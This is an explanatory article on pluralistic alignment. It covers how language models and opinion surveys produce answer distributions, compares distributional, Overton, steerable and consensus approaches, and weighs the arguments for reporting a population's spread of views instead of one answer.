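# Pluralistic alignment: why language models should represent how a population's answers are distributed instead of one consensus answer

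## Background: language models, alignment training and opinion surveys

Pluralistic alignment is AI research on how a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, should behave when its users disagree. One proposal, distributional pluralism, borrows its target from opinion polling. Developers would choose a population, estimate what share of it gives each answer to a question, and build a model that gives each answer with that probability. Judging this proposal requires knowing roughly how a model produces an answer and how a pollster estimates a percentage.

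A single survey question can illustrate both. In December 2018 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked adults in the United States to imagine deciding what the federal government should do to improve life for future generations. One item asked what priority they would give to increasing spending for education. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, prints the answers:

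| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A top priority | 53.8% |
| An important, but not a top priority | 34.0% |
| A lower priority | 8.2% |
| Should not be done | 3.9% |

These four shares form an answer distribution. A model's answer distribution is the share of probability it assigns to each possible answer. The figures only make sense together with the group they describe, called the reference population. For example, Pew Research Center's *Looking to the Future, Public Sees an America in Decline* (2019) reports that 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called education spending a top priority.

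### From next tokens to an answer distribution

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it receives, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting chosen by whoever runs the model. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In Jo's example, the probability of "umbrella" is the probability of "um" times the probability of "brella" after "um".

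Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this arithmetic because the answer is one letter. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave models survey questions with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. They ignored all other tokens, handled the "refused" option separately, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one, which gave the model's answer distribution for each question. Sampling many answers and counting them is slower, but it works even when a company doesn't release token probabilities.

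Temperature changes the distribution a good deal. Take an invented model that, at a temperature of 1, puts 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% on the four education answers:

| Temperature | Top priority | Important | Lower priority | Should not be done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.8% | 19.7% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 44.3% | 31.4% | 16.2% | 8.1% |

Halving the temperature squares each probability before rescaling, and doubling it takes the square root. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives "a top priority" every time, so the same logits can produce answers that resemble those of a divided public or a unanimous one. Temperature never changes the order of the answers, so, as Jo points out, no temperature will produce a perfect match if the model ranks the answers differently from the people.

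### Base models and the frequencies in their text

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the model to make the average penalty small. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

A model lowers this penalty by matching the frequencies in its training text. Suppose a phrase occurs 1,000 times in the text, followed 600 times by "yes" and 400 times by "no". If a model gives "yes" probability q and "no" probability 1 − q, its average penalty is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). At q = 0.9 the average is 0.98, because each of the 400 cases of "no" adds a large penalty. At q = 0.5 it is 0.69, and the minimum, 0.67, is at q = 0.6. So if the text comes from many authors who disagree, the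 prediction with the lowest penalty reproduces their disagreement in proportion. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) starts from the general result that a model free to take any form would minimise the penalty by giving each next token its observed frequency after the preceding text.

Real models only partly match the frequencies in their training text. Izzo compared the predictions of the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with counts from the Pile, the text collection they were trained on. On a sample balanced by phrase length and frequency, the match was almost perfect for 20% of cases, but there was a long tail of poor matches. The match generally improved with model size and training. The models did badly on common phrases that have many different likely continuations. A contested question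 seems similar, so a base model may also be a poor guide to how opinions are distributed, although Izzo did not study opinions and the Pythia models are small by commercial standards.

There is some evidence that the effect carries over from tokens to whole answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered immediately, meaning that answers with a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. It also found that later training can break this calibration. But calibration concerns questions with a right answer, so this is only indirect support for a claim about opinions.

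Two further problems make it harder for a base model to reproduce a population's views. First, most long strings of text occur once in the training data or never, so the model has no frequency to copy for a new survey question and has to generalise. Second, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) limits the frequency argument to training data that represent the task at hand, and web text does not represent a national electorate. People who post every day contribute far more of it than people who never post. Training therefore pulls the model towards the spread of views in the writing, which may be quite different from the spread among residents of any country.

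### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

A base model continues text, which is not quite the same as answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference by giving two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

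This further training, called alignment training, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with suitable answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The penalty is the same as before, so it still pushes the model to match the frequencies in its training data, but that data is now a much smaller set of examples.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows. Human raters see two answers to a prompt and pick the one they prefer. From many such choices developers train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a single score to any answer. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the usual assumption behind the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

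probability that a rater prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. The developers then adjust the language model so that it produces higher-scoring answers, typically with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

In this standard form, the score depends on the prompt and the answer but not on who did the rating. If 60% of the choices favour answer 1, the fitted gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every rater chooses answer 1 six times in ten or 60% of raters always choose it and 40% never do, so uncertainty within each rater and disagreement between raters can produce the same scores.

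Who the raters are therefore matters. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that annotators' judgments supply the "human preferences" that guide alignment, while project managers and paying clients often decide which values come first. Alignment training also now includes more than RLHF. Lambert describes a newer stage that rewards models for answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, but this stage has no obvious application to a question about education spending.

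### How a survey estimates population shares

Pew's 53.8% is an estimate too. In a probability survey, the pollster selects people at random and knows each person's chance of being selected, which justifies estimating a national share from a few thousand answers. In an online poll open to anyone, those chances are unknown.

The education question went to Pew's American Trends Panel, a group of randomly recruited adults who answer surveys repeatedly. For the December 2018 wave, Pew Research Center selected 3,397 panelists, of whom 2,524 responded. It deliberately sampled under-represented groups at higher rates, inviting every panelist who did not use the internet, 57% of panelists with a high school education or less, and only 4% of panelists who fell into none of its under-represented categories.

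Simply counting the answers in such a sample would give misleading results, so each respondent gets a weight. Someone drawn with a 4% chance represents 25 panelists, while someone drawn with certainty represents one. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches known figures for the population. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes the August 2026 wave, for which those figures include age, education, race, region, religion, party and the 2024 vote. Pew also trims the most extreme weights to make the estimates more precise. The estimated share for an answer is the total weight of the people who chose it, divided by the total weight of everyone who answered.

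Another random sample would have given a slightly different result. With n respondents of equal weight and a true share p, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is just under 2 points for 2,524 people and an even split. Pew reports 2.5 points because unequal weights reduce the precision to that of about 1,540 equally weighted people. The margin is much larger for small groups. In the August 2026 wave it was 1.6 points for all 5,166 respondents and 7.5 points for the 252 born in 2001 or later, so a model that differs from that group's estimated share by five points may still match the true share.

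The margin of error covers only random sampling error. Most people Pew approaches drop out between the first invitation and the finished questionnaire, and the cumulative response rate was 5.3% in the 2018 wave and 3% in the 2026 wave. Weighting corrects for this only to the extent that respondents think like nonrespondents of the same age, education, party and so on.

Data processing also affects the reported percentages. For the education question, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 41 December 2018 Final Topline* (2019) gives 54%, 33%, 8% and 5%, so the last answer is about a point higher than in Jo's version. Both sets of figures describe the same 2,524 people, so sampling error cannot explain the gap. The two versions may have weighted the responses differently.

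### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Most studies of models' answer distributions reuse existing polls, and two collections are used most. Santurkar and colleagues at Stanford University built OpinionQA from 15 American Trends Panel polls run from 2017 to 2021. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, driverless vehicles, race and privacy. The education question comes from the poll on America in 2050. For each question, OpinionQA gives the weighted answers of all respondents and of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

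The team lightly edited the questions, rewriting those that referred back to an earlier question so that each one stands alone. They left out questions whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. They also numbered the answer options in order, so that a distance measure can treat "a top priority" as closer to "important" than to "should not be done". The collection covers only the United States and is only in English. The team regards it as a way to find out whose views a model reflects, and warns against optimising models for it indiscriminately, since an exact match with American opinion may not be desirable.

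GlobalOpinionQA extends the method to many countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) took 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The latter is an academic project that requires a nationally representative sample of at least 1,200 adults in each country. The dataset gives one distribution of answers per country, with no breakdown by age or party. When Pew asked whether Germany had too much influence in European Union decisions, 86% of Greeks said it did, compared with 15% of Swedes and 13% of Germans.

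Coverage is uneven, and some questions have data from only one country. The published file, *llm global opinions*, also needs checking before use. Many entries are labelled "Non-national sample", so they may not represent the country named. The question in one row is whether overwhelming military force is the best way to defeat terrorism, but the answer options include statements about international cooperation on the coronavirus. For Australia, France and several other countries, all the recorded opinions in that row fall on options unrelated to terrorism. On rows like this, a researcher who doesn't clean the file will compare a model's answers with answers to a different question.

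## What it means for a model to match a population's answers

Distributional pluralism is a property of a model relative to a group of people. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define it in terms of likelihood: given a prompt, the model produces each possible response as often as the reference population would. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the same condition as a formula:

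P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is one possible answer and g is the reference population. The vertical bar means "given". P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y, and P_H is the share of people in g who give it. In Pew's question about education spending, y might be "a top priority" and g might be American adults in December 2018. P_H is then about 0.54, so a matching model would give that answer about 54% of the time. P_H is higher if g is Democrats and lower if g is Republicans.

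The ≈ sign is imprecise because P_H is a survey estimate with a margin of error, and neither paper sets a threshold for how close a model must come to it. Calling a model "distributionally pluralistic" therefore says very little without naming a population, a set of questions and a measure of distance.

A model can also match a population's answers overall without matching those of the groups inside it. In an invented example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size choose answer A. A model that swaps the two groups' shares still gets the overall figure of 50% right, but it misses each group's share by 60 percentage points. When a population is divided into non-overlapping groups, a model that gets every group's answers and size right will also be right about the whole population.

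### One question, five approaches

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the kinds of pluralism by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their hypothetical example, 50% of people want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions and 20% want to keep current access. Personalisation and consensus-seeking systems can also answer this question.

| Approach | What the system returns | What counts as success |
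|---|---|---|
| Distributional pluralism | "Expand broadly" in 50% of answers, "expand with exemptions" in 30%, "keep current access" in 20% | The shares match the residents' shares |
| Overton pluralism | One reply that sets out all three positions | The reply omits no reasonable position and adds no unreasonable one |
| Steerable pluralism | When told to put access for people with limited mobility first, an answer that does so | The answer follows from the stated priority |
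| Personalisation | The answer that suits one particular resident | That resident agrees |
| Consensus statement | One compromise, such as expansion with permits for disabled drivers | The members of a group accept it |

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues define the window as the set of all reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it, and developers may add restrictions such as safety rules. Popularity therefore affects only whether an answer is included. Keeping current access would appear in the reply whether it had 20% support or 45%. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn window produces false balance, and suggest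 that the reply could also report how much support each position has. Such a reply would include most of what distributional pluralism requires.

Steerable pluralism overlaps with distributional pluralism when the specified perspective belongs to a group. Residents over 65 disagree about car-free streets, so a faithful answer for them may have to be a distribution. A value such as access for people with limited mobility has no distribution of answers to match, so the test is whether the model's answer follows from that value. Wu and Bodhwani add that a change in the answer when a group is specified proves little, because a model may respond to "over 65" with a stereotype.

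Personalisation can produce the same overall split of answers as distributional pluralism. Suppose a model is given each resident's view and always returns it. Its answers across the city will split 50/30/20, but each resident will get the same answer every time. A second model samples from the city's shares without any information about who is asking. It will return a resident's own view only 38% of the time on average (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as a related but separate problem, since success at one does not imply success at the other.

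Systems that look for a statement most people accept are further from matching a population's answers. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built one at DeepMind and described it in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). Small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model drafted 16 candidate statements from these opinions. A reward model then used each participant's opinion to predict how strongly that person would agree with each candidate. A formula called a social welfare function combined the predictions into one score per candidate, and the system returned the highest-scoring candidate.

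The choice of formula can change which statement is selected. Suppose four residents would rate one statement about car-free streets 7, 7, 7 and 2 out of 7, and another 5, 5, 5 and 5. The first statement has the higher average, but the second wins if only the least satisfied person's rating counts. However, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the formulas in how participants rated the results.

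The system was fairly good at finding consensus. Participants preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time. When group members had started on different sides of a question, a statement won everyone's agreement in 40.8% of rounds. The statements also depended on who was in the group. When the system silently ignored some people's opinions, those people rated their agreement about half a point lower on the seven-point scale. A consensus system therefore responds to the range of views it receives without reporting that range. A compromise on car-free streets could read the same whether 20% or 40% of residents had wanted to keep current access. Bakker and colleagues warn that somebody could present such a statement as unanimous.

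Wu and Bodhwani use the kind of pluralism and the reference population to classify research published up to 14 October 2026. Of 70 works, 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and an empirically grounded population. Some appear more than once, which gives 38 entries:

| | Aggregate population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable pluralism | 0 | 7 | 9 |
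| Distributional pluralism | 3 | 10 | 5 |

An aggregate population is one that a study does not split by place or demographic group, so it can be a single country. More than half of the distributional entries concern countries or regions, perhaps because GlobalOpinionQA already provides national distributions. No eligible study examined which views count as reasonable within a particular country or subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani caution that the counts reflect their strict rules, and that the empty steerable cell is especially sensitive to how they coded the papers.

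### Sampling, stating and holding an estimate

The formula doesn't specify what it means for a model to "give" an answer with some probability. Read literally, it describes sampling. If someone asks about car-free streets in 1,000 separate conversations, about 500 answers should favour broad expansion, 300 exemptions and 200 keeping current access. A single answer can't show a match, because "expand broadly" is compatible with almost any distribution. A researcher who wants to fill an artificial town with simulated residents needs this kind of sampling. Whether an assistant should pick its opinions this way is a separate question, and Sorensen and colleagues themselves doubt that randomness suits settings such as customer support.

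A model can instead state the percentages. When asked what residents think, it replies "50%, 30% and 20%" every time. This is a factual claim about the city, and the model can make it without giving an opinion about streets.

A larger system can also use the estimate internally. If a model estimates a 50/30/20 split, for example, a program might treat the question as contested and request a reply that covers several positions. The user would see neither the percentages nor a randomly chosen opinion. The reward model of Bakker and colleagues has a similar role, although it predicts individuals' agreement rather than the shares of a population. A ranking step uses these predictions, and participants see only the chosen statement. Token probabilities can serve this purpose too, since a program can read them without sampling an answer.

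Doing well at one of these is weak evidence that a model will do well at another. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose among three options with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the same shares as in the streets example. Over 200 calls, it chose the first option 98% of the time. With a target of 70% and 30%, it chose the first option every time, although it gave the correct shares when asked to describe the distribution.

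Raising the temperature is not a practical remedy. For some targets, the top option's logit was more than 14 higher than the next option's. By the softmax formula, turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split requires a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

Jang and colleagues found the same thing with real opinions, using 100 questions from OpinionQA. They measured total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and runs from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. When GPT-4o stated the percentages, its average distance from Pew's results was 0.22. When it answered as 100 described people and the team counted the answers, the distance was 0.46. The two errors were almost uncorrelated across questions, so GPT-4o was generally no better at sampling answers to the questions where its stated percentages were more accurate.

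*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". It depends on the kind of model. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared base models with versions that had gone through alignment training, using 59 Pew questions about economics. For one pair with 32 billion parameters, the average distances were:

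| | Sampling | Stating |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| After alignment training | 0.43 | 0.19 |

Someone choosing between these two models would pick a different one depending on which meaning of "match" they had in mind.

### Facts, open questions and near-agreement

The definition also applies to questions with a correct answer. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain answering a survey question about how much an account with €2,000 would hold after two years at 10% annual compound interest. The correct answer is €2,420. Many real respondents got it wrong or said they didn't know, but simulated respondents described only by demographic details gave €2,420 almost every time. The distance between the simulated and human answers was 0.58. Adding each person's roughly 175 other survey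 answers to the description reduced the distance to 0.37, partly because the simulated respondents made more mistakes.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) describes a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which simulated people answer more accurately than real people do. With the most extreme model, a majority of simulated participants gave exactly correct answers to all ten general-knowledge questions.

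Whether this is a flaw in the definition depends on how the model is used. A pension planner who wants to know how people will misread a leaflet needs a model that reproduces their mistakes, while a bank's customers need the correct answer, €2,420. A model that states percentages can serve both, since it can give the correct answer and separately estimate how many people would get the question wrong.

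Sorensen and colleagues offer a partial solution for sampling by allowing only answers within a window of reasonableness. They propose it to exclude harmful opinions that are common, but it would also exclude errors. The model would then match only the people whose answers fall within the window. If a developer ruled out keeping current access, the streets distribution would become 62.5% and 37.5%, which describes no actual population of residents. They count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. The second condition could let errors through, because overwhelming majorities are sometimes wrong.

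For an open-ended question such as "What should the city do about its streets?", there is usually no survey to supply P_H, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. There is also no fixed list of answers. Two residents will rarely write the same sentence, so somebody has to sort the replies into categories before comparing shares, and the choice of categories affects the result. If "expand with exemptions" is split into one category for disabled drivers and another for deliveries, its 30% share is divided between them even though nobody has changed their mind.

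Grief-Albert and colleagues had models answer Pew's questions in free text, without seeing the options, and used a second language model to assign each reply to one of Pew's categories. The second model's agreement with an expert was 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is usable, if not especially precise, but Pew had already supplied both the categories and the human percentages. Without a survey, a claim that a model matches a population is best read as a forecast of what a survey would find, which may be true but can't be checked until someone surveys the population.

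When a population nearly agrees, a model can be right to give almost the same answer every time. If 97% of people give one answer, a model that always gives it is only 0.03 away from them, while one that splits its answers evenly between two options is 0.47 away. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) reports that no answer has more than 60% support in 56.8% of the question–country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, which leaves 43.2% with a clearly dominant answer. Even at a distance of 0.03, though, the model that never varies leaves out the other 3% of people entirely.

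### Randomness, variety and uncertainty

It is tempting to treat a model that gives varied answers as more representative than one that repeats itself. The streets example shows why this can mislead:

| Model's answers (broad / exemptions / keep) | Distance from 50 / 30 / 20 |
|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.50 |
| 20 / 30 / 50 | 0.30 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 0.20 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.17 |

The model in the second row has exactly as much variety as the residents, but it swaps the most and least popular answers. It does worse than the model in the last row, which picks at random without any information about the city. An even guess is also surprisingly hard to beat on real surveys. On the Pew questions that Grief-Albert and colleagues used, the even guess had an average distance of 0.27. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better when it stated percentages, with a distance of 0.14, but answers sampled from base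 models beat the even guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found that a model can appear to represent a group when it is guessing almost at random. They gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, questions from the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. People split almost evenly when asked their sex and overwhelmingly answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, but the base models' answers were about equally spread out on both questions. When the team randomised the order of the options, these models moved towards choosing each option equally often on every question. They therefore seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread, regardless of those groups' views. These are older models, and the questions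 are more about circumstances than opinions, but the same problem can affect any comparison that doesn't include even guessing as a baseline.

Matching a population's answers can be confused with calibration in the usual sense, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, partly because Sorensen and colleagues also call a distributionally pluralistic model "well-calibrated" to its population. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, show that the two can conflict. They used a dataset in which 100 people judged the logical relation between each pair of sentences, often disagreeing, and considered an ideal predictor that reproduces the human shares exactly. Its top answer always agrees with the majority, so the usual measure counts it as right 100% of the time. Because people disagree, its average confidence is only about 75%,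 which gives it a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier. Adjusting the classifier's temperature cut its calibration error to 0.03 but only reduced its distance from the human shares from 0.26 to 0.22.

Evidence is mixed on whether models are unsure where people disagree. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a commercial general-purpose model on 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of raters who called it toxic. The model returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text, and its confidence had almost no relation to how divided the raters were (a correlation of −0.04). Some specialist toxicity models did better. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports weak to moderate correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 for image classifiers. Yadav also points out that when half the raters call a comment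 toxic, the 50% reflects a split over values, not the chance that removing the comment is a mistake.

A model can give an accurate percentage without good evidence for it. Suppose one model has good evidence that residents are evenly divided over a new car-free street. Another lacks the evidence to choose between 90% support and 10% support, so it gives them equal weight. Both models will answer "yes" half the time, and both will match the population perfectly if the true share is 50%. Asking the models for a range as well as a percentage would reveal the difference, as would testing them on other streets where residents mostly agree.

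## The argument against returning one consensus answer

Matching a population's answers is only worth the trouble if a single answer leaves out something people need. The usual argument that it does has four premises:

1. On many questions, people disagree because their values or circumstances differ, not because some of them have made a mistake.
2. Returning one answer discards information that matters.
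3. Some tasks, such as planning a vaccination campaign, need the shares themselves.
4. When one model gives very many people the same answer, it can spread one view at the expense of others.

Supporters conclude that a model should represent how answers are distributed. But someone could accept all four premises and still support a weaker conclusion, such as that a model should describe the main views without estimating how common each one is. Testing a premise therefore means asking both whether it is true and whether it supports estimating how common each view is or only describing a variety of views.

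### 1. People disagree for reasons other than error

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and 21 language models in late 2023. They matched the British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values and was then asked to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something people around them would disagree over. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

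Participants mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on the importance of alignment with values, which averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26.

Participants chose their own topics, so differences in their ratings might come from the topic and not the person. To check this, the team looked for participants who had opened with nearly the same message. One such group, seven religious and seven non-religious people, had asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed when the question was the same. No model was the first choice of a majority, either. In the American sample, the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. Chance would give 25%, so people's preferences overlap a good deal.

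PRISM shows that people prefer different replies, but it gives weaker evidence about why. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds some noise to each person's ratings, and their participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the reasons. They used two collections of paired replies that developers use to train reward models. Four annotators had compared each of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, and three to five had scored each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. Leaving out cases where every annotator was close to indifferent, annotators disagreed about the better reply in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the causes, often more than one for each:

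| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reply | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals with different wording | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, technical level or an unclear prompt, so most were neither mistakes nor clashes of values. Someone who wants shorter replies needs a setting for length, and the share of the population that wants the same hardly matters to them.

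Judgments of safety are closer to values. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans of varied age and ethnicity rate the same 350 chatbot conversations for *DICES Dataset*, and later dropped 19 raters for poor-quality work. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) puts agreement in this dataset at 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Demographics predicted these safety ratings only weakly, although they predicted ratings of toxic comments and doctor-patient conversations well. Much of the disagreement about safety must then be noise or disagreement within groups, which figures broken down by age or ethnicity would miss.

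A serious objection to this premise is that some disagreement may be noise. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the material, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation from random variation. One way to tell the two apart is to go back to the annotators. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people took 500 pairs of sentences that earlier annotators had disagreed about, decided whether the second sentence was true, false or neither, given the first, and explained every label. At least a month later, each of them reviewed all the explanations anonymously, including their own.

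The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations. Even so, 37.6% of the sentence pairs had at least one label that nobody who had chosen it still defended. In one pair, the first sentence gave the price of a newspaper insert as perhaps as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second gave it as up to $5. One annotator had marked the second sentence true and another had marked it false. Both later changed their minds, which left "neither" as the only label. Deleting such undefended labels cut the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50. If full agreement means one label per pair, error accounted for about a third of the labels beyond the first.

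Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed the remaining disagreement in the same judgments. Disagreement should cluster on the difficult sentences if everyone is aiming at one truth, whereas particular annotators should keep accepting each other's reasoning if people have stable readings of their own. Chew and colleagues conclude that stable readings fit better, but their figures look more mixed. The variance was 0.94 between sentence pairs, 1.16 between the people judging the explanations, and only 0.23 for particular pairings of annotators. There were only four judges, and the variance between them could simply mean that some were stricter than others. The team also cautions that a shared shortcut or shared training could produce the same pattern.

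The premise is still sound, but not for questions with a correct answer, such as how much a savings account will hold after two years. Where it does apply, errors are a good reason to clean the data before computing the share of people who gave each answer, but they don't justify assuming that the remaining disagreement has one right answer.

### 2. One answer hides how divided people are

Suppose that 52% of residents in one city and 95% in another want a new tram line. A model that returns the majority answer will give "build it" for both:

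| | 52/48 city | 95/5 city |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Build it | Build it |
| Residents who disagree with that answer | 48% | 5% |
| Chance that two random residents disagree | 50% | 9.5% |
| Change in support that would reverse the majority | Just over 2 points | Just over 45 points |

The majority answer is also fragile in the first city. A survey with a margin of error of 2.5 points couldn't establish which side was ahead. If support fell by three points, the model's answer would reverse, although 97% of residents might not have changed their minds.

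An average can also hide disagreement. If half the residents rate the tram 1 out of 7 and the other half rate it 7, the average is 4, a rating nobody gave. The average would also be 4 if everyone were lukewarm. But opinion doesn't always split into two camps, and sometimes people do hold the middle position. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies to everyday chatbot prompts. Some replies leaned towards traditional values, some towards secular ones, and some were balanced. People's overall scores formed a single hump around the balanced position, though a substantial proportion of people were well to either side. Part of the hump may come from the scoring, since someone who chose traditional replies half the time and secular ones the other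 half would also score in the middle.

Taking the majority answer to each question separately can also produce a set of views that nobody holds. Imagine three residents and three proposals:

| | Trams | Cycle lanes | Higher parking fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resident B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Resident C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No resident supports all three. A model that matches the shares one question at a time can still produce this combination. If it independently answers "yes" to each proposal two-thirds of the time, it will support all three in about 8 out of 27 conversations, or 30%. Avoiding this requires data on which opinions occur together, which the percentages for single questions don't include.

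Standard alignment training can lose most of the information about annotators' disagreement before a model answers anyone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for two replies differed by an average of 1.57 when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they disagreed, so it still favored one reply fairly clearly when annotators were divided. A version that predicted a spread of ratings for each reply was better at identifying which pairs divided annotators.

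The shares are useful before a decision, even when the decision itself needs one choice, such as whether the city builds the tram. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences can be useful when a system has to act. Before that point, a 52/48 split may be a good reason to run a trial or change the route, while a 95/5 split probably isn't.

The overall average can also hide who loses from a choice. Kirk and colleagues simulated random groups of PRISM participants picking one model for everybody. Groups of 100 white Americans tended to pick models that suited the American sample better on average than those picked by representative groups of 100 Americans, but non-white participants were worse off.

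Given this objection, the premise supports knowing the distribution when choosing an answer, but not choosing one at random. Percentages alone are also not enough to make a decision, because 52% might mildly support a proposal that would make the other 48% lose their homes.

### 3. Some tasks need the shares

*Demographic Pluralism* gives vaccination messages as an example. Even when the medical evidence is clear, people's attitudes vary with their trust in institutions, their religious beliefs and their experience. Consider two invented towns, each with 10,000 adults:

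| Attitude | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Will get vaccinated | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Willing, but can't easily reach a clinic | 2,500 | 500 |
| Worried about side effects | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Will refuse | 500 | 500 |

The most common answer and the list of views are the same in both towns, but the towns need different plans. Town A needs evening openings or a mobile clinic, while Town B needs nurses with time to answer questions. A health department that saw only the most common answer or only the list would have no reason to treat the two towns differently.

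Listing the reasonable views is often enough for someone making up their own mind. A resident unsure about the tram mainly needs the considerations on each side, and Sorensen and colleagues point out that exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation. The resident may not care how many neighbours agree, but the planner needs to know how many people hold each view in order to decide where to put staff and money.

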